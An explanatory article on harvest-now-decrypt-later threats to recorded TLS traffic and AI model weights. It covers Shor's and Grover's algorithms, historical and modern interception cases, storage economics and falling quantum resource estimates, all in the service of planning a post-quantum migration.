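# Harvest now, decrypt later: judging the risk to long-lived secrets and moving them to post-quantum encryption

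## How recorded traffic can be decrypted years later

Harvest now, decrypt later is the practice of recording encrypted data today and storing it until a new computer or a mathematical advance makes it possible to decrypt, which may take ten or twenty years. Three US agencies warned of the strategy by name in August 2023, in a notice that Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* quotes. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, said that adversaries were already doing this, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*.

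The weak point is how the two sides agree on a key. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same secret key, protects most of any encrypted message. The usual cipher is AES, and AES-256 is the version with 256-bit keys. But two computers that have never been in contact share no key, so they begin with key establishment, a public-key step in which they agree on one over an open line. For decades that step has relied on RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves, and a large and reliable enough quantum computer would break all three. Nobody has built such a machine, called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, and Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* describes it as still in development.

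Post-quantum cryptography replaces current public-key methods with ones that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist both ordinary and quantum attacks. The US standards agency NIST published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key establishment. By late October 2025, most human traffic through Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Switching to post-quantum encryption doesn't protect traffic that was recorded before the switch.

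Governments worry most about their national security systems, which hold classified information or serve military and intelligence functions. The NSA keeps a list of approved algorithms for these systems, called CNSA 2.0. AI companies have a newer kind of secret, their model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. When a company copies them between data centres, it sends them over the network in a long encrypted transfer.

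### One connection from start to finish

Most encrypted web traffic runs over Transport Layer Security (TLS). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current version. Suppose one data centre (the client) sends a large file to another (the server), and the two still use a purely elliptic-curve key exchange, X25519.

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Everyone starts from the same public point, G. Adding *a* copies of G together gives the point *a*G, and shortcuts make this quick even when *a* has more than seventy digits. Finding *a* from G and *a*G is called the discrete logarithm problem. No published method lets an ordinary computer solve it at this size in any useful time.

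The session then goes like this:

1. The client picks a random secret number *a* and sends A = *a*G. The message that carries A, the ClientHello, also holds a random value, the protocol versions and ciphers the client accepts, and usually the name of the server it wants. All of it travels in the clear.
2. The server picks its own secret number *b* and replies with B = *b*G, another random value and its choice of cipher. This message, the ServerHello, is also in the clear. Everything after it travels under encryption.
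3. The client computes *a*B and the server computes *b*A. Both come to *ab*G, which gives them the shared secret.
4. Each side feeds the shared secret into a key-derivation function, along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the two hello messages. Out come the handshake keys, under which the server sends its certificate, a signature and a final integrity check.
5. A further round of derivation takes in the fingerprint of everything up to that check and produces the application keys, one for each direction.
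6. The file crosses in records of at most 16,384 bytes, which the sender encrypts under its application key with, say, AES-256.

Someone copying every packet ends up with a good deal of this, and the parts they lack all hang on one problem.

| Part of the session | What the recorder holds | After a later break of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, the random values, the choice of cipher | Readable copies | The starting point of the attack |
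| The secret numbers *a* and *b* | Nothing | *a* follows from A, or *b* from B |
| The shared secret | Nothing | One multiplication, *a*B, gives it |
| Handshake and application keys | Nothing | They follow from the shared secret and the recorded messages |
| Certificate, signature, file | Encrypted copies | Readable |

The attacker needs only one of the two secret numbers. With *a*, the attacker computes *a*B as the client did and repeats the key derivation. The handshake keys require nothing else beyond the two hellos, so the attacker derives them first and uses them to decrypt the certificate and the rest of the handshake. The application keys depend on those decrypted messages, so the attacker derives them next. An ordinary computer can do all of this in a moment.

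Changing keys in the middle of a long transfer does not help either. TLS has a message for this, but it computes each new traffic secret from the one before, so an attacker who has the first can compute all the rest. If the recording is missing the beginning of the connection, however, the attacker does not have A and B. There is then no key exchange to solve, and the attacker would have to break AES itself.

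### Forward secrecy and its limit

Older versions of TLS allowed a simpler key exchange, in which the client generated a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term RSA public key. Anyone who had recorded years of this traffic and then stole the matching private key could decrypt all of it. TLS 1.3 removed this option. Each full handshake now uses fresh values of *a* and *b* (the 2026 revision forbids reusing them between connections), and the server uses its long-term key only for signing, not for deriving session keys. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server from then on but cannot use it to decrypt earlier sessions.

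This property is called forward secrecy. According to Rescorla, it holds only if both ends have erased the session key and anything that could recreate it, including the private numbers used to compute A and B.

This protection works because the client and server delete *a* and *b*, leaving nothing to steal later. But an attacker who can break the exchange doesn't need to steal *a*. They can compute it from A, which is in the recording, because A and G together determine *a*. Deleting *a* and *b* within a second of the session's end doesn't prevent this.

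Forward secrecy still makes more work for the attacker. With the older RSA key exchange, a single factorisation let an attacker decrypt every session protected by that key, whereas fresh values force the attacker to solve each session separately. That could be a serious obstacle for an agency hoping to read a whole country's traffic, but it is much less of one for somebody who knows which connection carried the file they want.

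Two shortcuts in TLS remove even this protection. A returning client can resume with a key left over from an earlier session, and TLS then lets both sides skip the new key exchange. A resuming client can also send "early data" in its first message, encrypted under a key derived only from the old session. An attacker who recorded the earlier session and breaks it also gets the leftover key, and can then decrypt any recorded traffic that relied on that key alone.

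### What Shor's algorithm does to RSA and elliptic curves

The best-known way to break the key exchange dates from 1994. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of digits. RSA relies on factoring being hard, and Diffie-Hellman on discrete logarithms being hard.

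In factoring, the quantum computer is used only to find the length of a cycle. If *n* is the number to be factored and *x* is chosen at random, the cycle appears in the remainders that *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on leave when divided by *n*. Unless *x* shares a factor with *n*, which would already give a factor, the remainders eventually reach 1 and then repeat in a cycle of length *r*. This means *n* divides *x*ʳ − 1. If *r* is even and *h* is half of it, *x*ʳ − 1 is the product of *x*ʰ − 1 and *x*ʰ + 1. As long as *n* does not divide *x*ʰ + 1, the greatest common divisor of *n* and *x*ʰ − 1 is a proper factor of *n*.

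Shor mentions the case *n* = 33 and *x* = 5, where *r* is 10. Half of *r* is 5, and 5⁵ = 3,125 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 33. Subtracting 1 gives 22, whose greatest common divisor with 33 is 11. For a number with two prime factors, as in RSA, a random *x* yields a factor at least half the time.

It is hard for an ordinary computer to find *r* because *r* can be hundreds of digits long. The quantum computer puts a register into a superposition of all exponents from zero up to some limit *q*, which lies between *n*² and 2*n*², and computes the corresponding remainders within that superposition. It then applies a Fourier transform, which picks the period out of a repeating signal. The amplitudes largely cancel except near multiples of *q*/*r*. Measuring the register returns a single number that is probably close to one of these multiples (in the toy case, with *q* reduced to 256,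 a multiple of 25.6). Classical arithmetic then recovers *r* from that number, though the quantum computation may have to be run a few times.

Computing discrete logarithms takes two such transforms instead of one. Shor worked with whole numbers modulo a prime, but the idea also works for elliptic curves. Since A is *a*G, raising *v* by 1 and lowering *u* by *a* doesn't change the point *u*G + *v*A, so the expression repeats in a pattern whose spacing is the secret number *a*. Cloudflare accordingly lists both RSA and elliptic curves among the things quantum computers break.

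Using longer keys doesn't solve the problem. By Shor's count, the quantum work grows roughly as the square of the key's length, so doubling the length of an RSA key requires a little over four times the effort from the attacker. Separately, estimates of how many qubits a real attack needs have been falling.

Recorded traffic could also be decrypted without a quantum computer. In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. Unlike a software flaw, which an update can fix, a mathematical flaw in a key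 exchange affects every recording already made of it.

### Why AES-256 holds

Nobody has found a cycle in AES for Shor's method to work on. The general quantum attack on a cipher is Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020) calculates that searching the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys of AES-256 this way takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The common summary that "quantum computers halve the key length" is right about the number of steps but overstates the threat, because Grover's steps have to run one after another.

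Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues designed circuits for a single step of Grover's key search in *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (2019). One of their shallower designs for AES-256 is about 2,000 layers of gates deep, so the whole search would take around 2¹³⁹ layers. NIST has assumed that a quantum computer might run 2⁶⁴ gates in sequence in a decade and 2⁹⁶ in a millennium, as *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) restates. Dividing the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. On these numbers, an attacker who wanted an AES-256 key within a thousand years would need about 2⁸⁵ (a 26-digit number) quantum computers running in parallel.

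AES-128 has a thinner margin, which matters because TLS 1.3 requires software to support it and only recommends AES-256. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) presented circuits for attacking all three key sizes, and estimates of the gates needed have fallen since. NIST estimated that an attack on AES-128 would take 2¹⁷⁰ gates divided by the permitted circuit depth, and Jaques and colleagues lowered the 2¹⁷⁰ to 2¹⁵⁷. An attack allowed to run for a decade would still need 2⁹³ gates. Nobody is going to do that soon, but there is little reason to choose the shorter key for a file that must stay secret for decades.

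All of this assumes that AES is an ideal cipher, one with no internal structure to exploit. Grover's search is provably the best possible attack on an ideal cipher, but nobody has proved that AES is one. The evidence for it is that people keep trying to break AES and failing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the latest progress in July, a new attack that researchers found using an AI model. The attack works on AES with some of its scrambling rounds removed and does not affect any system in use.

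### Why signatures are different

The server's signature in step 4 also uses public-key cryptography, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve signatures just as it breaks the exchange. But breaking the signature doesn't help an attacker read recorded traffic, because the signature contains no hidden message. It lets the client check, while connecting, that B came from the real server and not from someone in between. An attacker who works out the signing key in 2040 can forge new signatures, but can't interfere with a connection that the client checked and closed in 2026.

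Key establishment is therefore more urgent to replace than signatures, and US policy follows that order. Help Net Security reports that federal agencies must move their most sensitive systems to quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures a year later.

The exception is equipment that still trusts an old key. A router or a weapons system may check each firmware update against a public key built into its hardware. Once a forger can compute the private key from that public key, the device will accept malicious firmware as genuine, however old it is. In December 2026, the NSA warned that such firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in components that all later checks depend on) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.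 Owners can still prevent this attack by replacing the device before its key can be broken. To avoid that expense, the NSA advises buying new devices with quantum-resistant protections from the start, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* also reports.

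## Judging whether anyone is recording your traffic

An organisation cannot tell from its own network whether someone is recording its traffic. A tap on an optical fibre takes a little of the light and lets the rest through, so every packet still arrives on time. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tapping sets off no alerts and leaves no forensic trace. An organisation therefore has to judge the risk from known cases of spying on others and from how easily a spy could reach the route its own traffic takes.

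### Venona

The best-documented case began in 1939, when the US Army's codebreaking service, a forerunner of the NSA, started collecting encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. Nobody studied them until February 1943, when the project later codenamed Venona began. It ran until 1980, and Benson wrote a history of it. The practice may be older, since *PQC in Context* (Diffie, 2026) dates it to at least the First World War, though the example it gives is Venona.

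Soviet clerks encrypted each message twice. They replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a one-time pad, whose pages only the sender and the recipient had. If nobody ever uses a page twice, no computer of any kind can break the result, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. But the Soviet producer of the pads printed about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to NSA's *VENONA An Overview*. When two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ share the same random digits *k*, a codebreaker can subtract one encrypted text from the other:

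(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

The random digits cancel out, leaving the difference between two strings of code numbers. The code numbers have patterns because people use some words far more than others. The Americans still had to reconstruct a codebook they had never seen, and Meredith Gardner, the project's main translator, didn't break into it until 1946.

The Americans exploited a mistake rather than breaking the cipher itself, so how much they could read depended on how often the mistake occurred. They could read 49 percent of the telegrams that the Soviet intelligence office in New York sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942. Passages encrypted with properly used pages remain unreadable. A collector waiting for a quantum computer doesn't need the sender to make a mistake, but does need a more powerful quantum computer than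 anyone has built.

The old messages were still very useful. In December 1946 Gardner read a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. According to Benson, messages decrypted between 1948 and 1951 exposed Klaus Fuchs, Donald Maclean, Kim Philby and other Soviet agents. Codebreakers couldn't break messages from 1942 and 1943 until a second breakthrough a decade later. Between 1978 and 1980 the NSA issued 39 more messages translated for the first time, some of them significant, though mainly for research into past espionage. The agency then closed the project, partly because the material was too old to investigate.

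Moscow found out early. A Soviet agent worked in the American codebreakers' Russian section from 1945, and Philby received summaries of the translations while posted to Washington. The Soviets could have changed their later encryption in response but, as Benson remarks, they could not get the old messages back.

### Bulk collection from fibre

Venona involved thousands of telegrams. Evidence that agencies collect on the scale of the internet comes mainly from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. That summer the Guardian reported that the British agency GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 fibre-optic links under a programme called Tempora. GCHQ kept the content it collected for about three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for about thirty. During that time analysts searched for what they wanted to keep.

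The case of Muscular, a joint programme of GCHQ and the NSA, is closer to that of an AI company that copies model weights between sites. The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the two agencies were copying traffic from the private links that Google and Yahoo used between their data centres. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), a law journal article, also mentions Google's links, but qualifies the claim with "apparently". Both companies had treated these links as internal and left much of the traffic on them unencrypted, so the agencies could read that traffic immediately, without waiting for a quantum computer.

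The documents therefore show that governments can access a company's traffic between data centres without its knowledge, but not that anyone stored encrypted traffic from those links for decades. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout cited both programmes in June 2026 as signs that the US and its adversaries were already gathering encrypted data to decrypt later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, he also conceded that nobody had confirmed such schemes and that the evidence shows only the capability.

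Published US rules allow intelligence agencies to keep some encrypted messages longer than they could keep the same messages in plain text. Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2015 generally sets a five-year limit on keeping certain communications collected without a court order, but it makes an exception for encrypted ones. The NSA's procedures for surveillance of foreigners under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act similarly let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they are of use to its codebreakers. These rules only permit storage, and how much the NSA actually keeps under them is secret.

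### Diverted routes

A collector without access to the fibre can try to divert the traffic through a network it controls. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without verifying them. If a network falsely announces someone else's addresses, nearby routers may start sending it traffic meant for those addresses, which it can copy and pass on.

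Internet traffic is often misrouted, by accident or design. For about eighteen minutes in April 2010, China Telecom spread false routes for about 15 percent of the internet's destinations, including US military networks. Tech Monitor reports that traffic from Canada to South Korea repeatedly ended up in China in 2016, and that data from more than 200 networks passed through Russia in 2020.

The largest recent count of suspected hijacks comes from *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on China. The committee found nearly 109,000 cases between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced American IP addresses without authorisation. It labelled them high-confidence hijacks but accepted that some may have been mistakes or mismanagement, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe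 finds* (2026). More than 4,200 of the cases involved networks controlled by China Mobile.

Routing records can show that a network announced the wrong addresses, but not whether anyone copied or kept the packets. China Telecom's US subsidiary had no independent records of its traffic flows, so its staff could not tell whether the parent company had changed routes involving its American equipment. Yuval Shavitt, a professor at Tel Aviv University who has studied these diversions for years, told Tech Monitor that their purpose was "beyond our ability to investigate".

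Another reason not to count every diversion as a harvest is that a diversion may capture only one direction of the traffic. A false announcement of a server's addresses attracts only the packets going to that server. The server's reply, which contains its half of the key exchange, normally returns by the usual route, and without that half even a quantum computer could not recover the shared secret. To make a usable recording, the collector must capture both directions from the start of the connection, for example by diverting the return traffic too. Tapping the right cable, or controlling a router that both directions cross, is a more dependable way to do that.

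### Intruders inside the carriers

A Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon breached at least nine US telecommunications and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The intruders reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. They also recorded phone calls of very senior American political figures, according to a former White House official cited in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. According to the FBI, the campaign hit organisations in more than 80 countries.

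In this case investigators have evidence of theft as well as access, but the group is known to have taken mostly call records and conversations that it could use immediately. We can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that it also copied encrypted internet traffic, since many large routers have built-in functions for capturing or mirroring packets. Engineers use these functions to diagnose faults, and an intruder can use them to record traffic. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI and their foreign partners warned that Chinese state hackers had used such functions on compromised routers to target administrators' login traffic, which helps an intruder move further into a network.

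The House committee looked for a connection between these intrusions and Chinese carriers. It found that China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers associated with Salt Typhoon over four days in September 2024. The network may only have been carrying traffic for a customer, and the committee did not claim that the routes proved the company's involvement.

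Customers have little way of knowing whether their carrier is now secure. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell spent months asking AT&T and Verizon for documents to support their claims of security, but the companies refused to release the security reviews they had cited. Ordinary customers are even less likely than a senator to obtain such reviews, so they should not rely on a carrier's assurance.

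### What officials say and what sceptics answer

Official US warnings about harvesting have become more definite. In August 2023, three US agencies warned only that attackers "could" target sensitive information for later decryption (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2023). The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), still treated harvesting as a risk. In October, the NSA warned that threat actors had already adopted the tactic, ExecutiveGov reported. Alongside its advisory of 2 December, the agency said that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information", in the words of an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

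The NSA may well know this from its own spying, and it has collected enough traffic itself to recognise the practice in others. But it also has a reason to state the threat firmly, because it wants organisations to change their encryption quickly. No public case settles the matter, since nobody has exposed an archive of encrypted traffic that a government was keeping to decrypt with a quantum computer.

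Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made the sceptical case to Tech Monitor in early 2023. He thought harvesting was plausible and cited Venona, but he was convinced that Western, Russian and Chinese agencies cared much more about exploiting existing holes in telecoms networks than about storing traffic for a future quantum computer. He considered the quantum risk to civilian uses of cryptography "vastly overhyped". Salt Typhoon, which became public the following year, fits his account of the agencies' priorities fairly well.

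Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, replied that stolen data doesn't show what the thief means to do with it. He called harvesting a sensible working assumption, which is a more modest claim than the NSA's. Andersen Cheng, who founded a company that sells post-quantum encryption, said that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies had warned that the attacks were happening, but he could not recall any agency identifying a specific incident as one. He argued that agencies would never do so because it would reveal how they had detected the attack. He may be right, but agencies would also have identified no incidents if there were none to report.

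A better reply is that if the sceptics are wrong, an organisation that waits for a proven case can protect only what it sends from then on. According to MeriTalk, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that governments tend to pay for security after an incident, and that doing so here would mean losing. This is a good argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't make it more likely that anyone is recording a particular link.

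### What it costs to keep a recording

Part of the dispute is about data volume. A fast link between data centres may carry 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes per second, or 4.32 petabytes (4,320 terabytes) a day when full. A collector can't compress this traffic much, because well-encrypted data looks random and random data doesn't compress. A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) might take up 2 terabytes and would cross the same link in 40 seconds.

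Suppose storage costs $1 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for their slowest archives. Keeping one copy for ten years would then cost $120 per terabyte.

| What the collector keeps | Terabytes | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One 2-terabyte checkpoint | 2 | $240 |
| One such checkpoint every day for a year | 730 | $88,000 |
| A full 400 Gb/s link for one day | 4,320 | $520,000 |
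| The same link for one year | 1.58 million | $190 million |
| A year's traffic at one large interconnection company | 68 million | $8.2 billion |

The volume in the last row is for 2024 and is quoted by Blanco-Romero and colleagues. They conclude that keeping intercepted traffic is economically trivial for a state, which is clearly true for a selected file. A rich government could also afford to keep everything from a few important links. Doing the same for hundreds of links would cost tens of billions of dollars, so a collector working at that scale has to choose what to keep.

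Collectors can choose which encrypted traffic to store because they can still see the addresses at both ends, the timing and size of a transfer and, usually, the server's name. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that name, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues argue that it would push collectors towards storing more traffic indiscriminately. It does little for a company whose data centres have recognisable addresses, because a two-terabyte transfer between them stands out even when the server's name is hidden.

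The collector also does not need to know in advance which connections will matter. It can hold everything for a short time, as GCHQ did with Tempora, and then discard all but the long transfers. Holding everything first lets it keep the key exchange, which comes at the start of a connection, before anyone can see how much data will follow.

Once a quantum computer can recover a connection's private numbers, a recording of the traffic is enough to decrypt it. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested this with four common encryption protocols: TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3, QUIC (which carries much web traffic) and SSH (which administrators use to control remote machines). They captured connections on a test machine and altered the software to log the private numbers that a quantum computer would have recovered. Using only those numbers and the captured packets, they rebuilt the session keys and decrypted the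 data every time. The test did not cover getting access to the traffic or building the quantum computer, the two hardest parts of a real attack.

Anderson's doubts are therefore strongest for masses of ordinary traffic, most of which would never be worth the cost of storing. They carry much less weight for an organisation that a foreign government already wants to spy on and that sends large files over a route this government can reach, because the cost of storage does not protect such an organisation.

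### Questions to ask about a route

A company may own the routers at both ends of a link and still lease the cable, or only a share of its capacity, from somebody else. It should first ask who owns each stretch of fibre and who can enter the buildings where the signal is amplified or handed over. "Private link" on a contract often means only that other customers can't use the link, and Google's private links were tapped despite being private in that sense.

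It should then ask which carriers handle the traffic, including subcontractors and whoever supplies the backup path. A carrier that Salt Typhoon breached should be able to explain how it removed the intruders and who checked. Knowing who else has equipment in the same buildings also helps. Defense One reports that China Mobile's US subsidiary listed sites in 27 data centres and interconnection facilities, some of which connected it to private networks that major US technology companies use. A shared building is a reason to ask how its operator controls the cabling and cross-connections, although sharing one doesn't give a carrier access to its neighbour's cable.

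The countries along the route matter because governments can compel carriers to cooperate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist state intelligence work, although Beijing denies that this extends to illegal espionage. Britain and the United States can also legally demand access, and Tempora and Muscular show that friendly countries collect traffic too. A company should trace where the cable physically runs, since two data centres in one country may have a backup path through another.

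The last question is whether the traffic follows the route specified in the contract. Engineers can watch for unexpected BGP announcements of the company's addresses and configure routers to reject announcements from networks not authorized to make them. They should also keep their own records of routes and traffic volumes long enough to investigate a diversion discovered months later. These checks can reveal a diversion but not a tap on the correct route. If the answers show that an adversary could reach the link, it is safer to assume that the adversary has recorded any transfer worth the small cost of storing it.

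## Estimating when a recording could be decrypted

The break date of a recording is the date on which an adversary can first decrypt it. This requires either a large enough quantum computer or a better way to solve the mathematical problem behind the key exchange. Physicists publish detailed estimates of the quantum computer required, and anyone can compare these with existing machines. A mathematical advance may come with no such warning, and the announcements of December 2026 have made that possibility harder to dismiss.

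### Physical and logical qubits

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits are the hardware, such as small superconducting circuits or single atoms held in place by lasers. All of them produce errors, and people who design attacks usually assume one error in every thousand operations. At that rate, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 operations almost never does. Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations to break the keys in use today.

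Error correction spreads one qubit's worth of information over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit. An unknown quantum state can't be copied as a backup, and reading a qubit directly would destroy its superposition, so the machine repeatedly checks whether groups of neighbouring qubits are still consistent with one another. These checks show where an error has probably occurred without revealing the information, and an ordinary computer works out the correction. The most studied scheme is the surface code, in which the qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours.

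A code's distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without the checks detecting them. If the hardware's error rate is below a threshold, each increase in distance divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor. Reliability therefore improves much faster than the number of qubits grows.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, uses patches of 2(*d* + 1)² physical qubits, where *d* is the code distance. At a distance of 25, one logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits and should fail about once in 10¹⁵ rounds of checks. The failure rate needs to be low because the machine would run for 12 hours with up to 1,600 logical qubits and a million rounds a second, which gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances to fail. About 93 percent of runs would finish without a failure.

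The Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, uses far more resources than other operations because it consumes "magic states" that the machine has to produce in a separate area. Researchers therefore describe an attack by its number of logical qubits, which largely determines the size of the machine, and its number of Toffoli gates, which largely determines the running time.

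### How the estimate for RSA fell twentyfold

The traditional benchmark is RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break one key in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a run time of under a week. He kept the earlier hardware assumptions: a flat grid of qubits, one error per thousand gates, a microsecond for each round of error checks and ten microseconds for the control system to react. The reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods, mainly three of them.

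One was a way to calculate with much smaller numbers. Shor's algorithm needs the remainder of a huge power after division by *n*, the number to be factored. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to run it without holding all 2,048 bits of that remainder, which designers had long assumed was necessary. Their machine works out the power modulo one small prime at a time, which takes only 21 bits in Gidney's version. It then uses a precomputed table to convert each result into a contribution to the final remainder, and adds up the contributions. Rounding errors add up in this sum, but they don't grow out of control as they would in a long multiplication. The machine can therefore keep just 33 bits of the running total, because a pattern that repeats approximately is enough to find the cycle.

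The 2019 design needed about 6,190 logical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), and the 2025 design needs about 1,400. Using fewer qubits requires more computation. The 2019 attack used 3 billion Toffoli gates, while Chevignard and co-authors needed 2 trillion. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion, partly by using lookup tables to handle several bits at once and partly by merging the step that erases one intermediate result with the step that computes the next.

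The second saving was in storage. Most of the logical qubits hold the exponent and sit idle most of the time. Gidney packed these more densely by adding another layer of checks across many patches, so that each takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Finally, he used a less resource-intensive way to make magic states, called cultivation, so he needed only six small factories for them.

| Part of Gidney's machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits each | Physical qubits in total |
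|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace and magic-state factories | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds the total up to a million in case the storage works less well than planned. One run takes about 12 hours, and breaking a key takes about nine runs. He estimates 4.96 days per key, including an allowance for failed runs.

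He sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same hardware assumptions, but other researchers have changed those assumptions. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for the same RSA key. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare, so the error-correcting code has much less to correct. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) spreads the work over connected modules of atoms. These lower estimates are worth taking seriously, but they rest on hardware that nobody has yet operated at anything like that scale.

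### Elliptic curves need a smaller machine

Most modern connections use an elliptic curve such as X25519 to agree on a key, so the RSA figures matter less for recorded traffic. Curve keys are about an eighth as long as RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers. Their shorter length was a reason to prefer them, but it also makes them easier for a quantum computer to break.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in March 2026, estimates the resources needed for two versions of an attack on a 256-bit curve. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits of the kind Gidney assumed. The paper allows 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so 70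 million gates would take 18 minutes and 90 million would take 23 minutes. In 2022, another group had estimated that breaking the same curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026).

Babbush and colleagues studied secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Their method needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of a curve's numbers, whatever the curve, and X25519 uses 255-bit numbers. Attacking a recorded X25519 exchange should therefore take about the same computing resources, although Google has not published a separate estimate for it.

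The researchers kept the circuits secret to avoid giving attackers the design. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm a claim without seeing the information behind it. A program ran the secret circuit for the main step, adding two points on the curve, on 9,000 random inputs and certified the circuit's size and answers.

Outsiders soon improved on Google's result in a public contest, which the company Eigen Labs started in May using Google's checking software. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that more than 100 people took part. In about two months they cut the resources needed for a point addition, measured as qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates, by 86 percent, to less than half of Google's figure. The comparison is rough because Google counted some resources differently.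 *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), the paper about the contest, acknowledges that the score also ignores how much of the work a machine could do in parallel.

By November, a complete attack also required fewer computing resources. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design by Häner and others that uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates. At Google's assumed speed, running that design would take about ten minutes.

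An early quantum computer might make an error before it got through 39 million gates, so Guang and colleagues replaced the long run with 102 shorter ones. Each yields partial information about the key, and an ordinary computer combines the results. Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates, and can tolerate an error rate almost four times as high. But the total work is much greater, and at Google's speed a key would take about five hours.

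They also proved that splitting can't help much more than this. A run that is too short reveals almost nothing about the key, so within their budget splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of 1.86 at most. The rest of their reduction came from more efficient arithmetic, some of which uses symmetries that secp256k1 has and the X25519 curve lacks. Splitting might let the first capable machine attack a key somewhat earlier, but it doesn't make the attack possible on a small machine.

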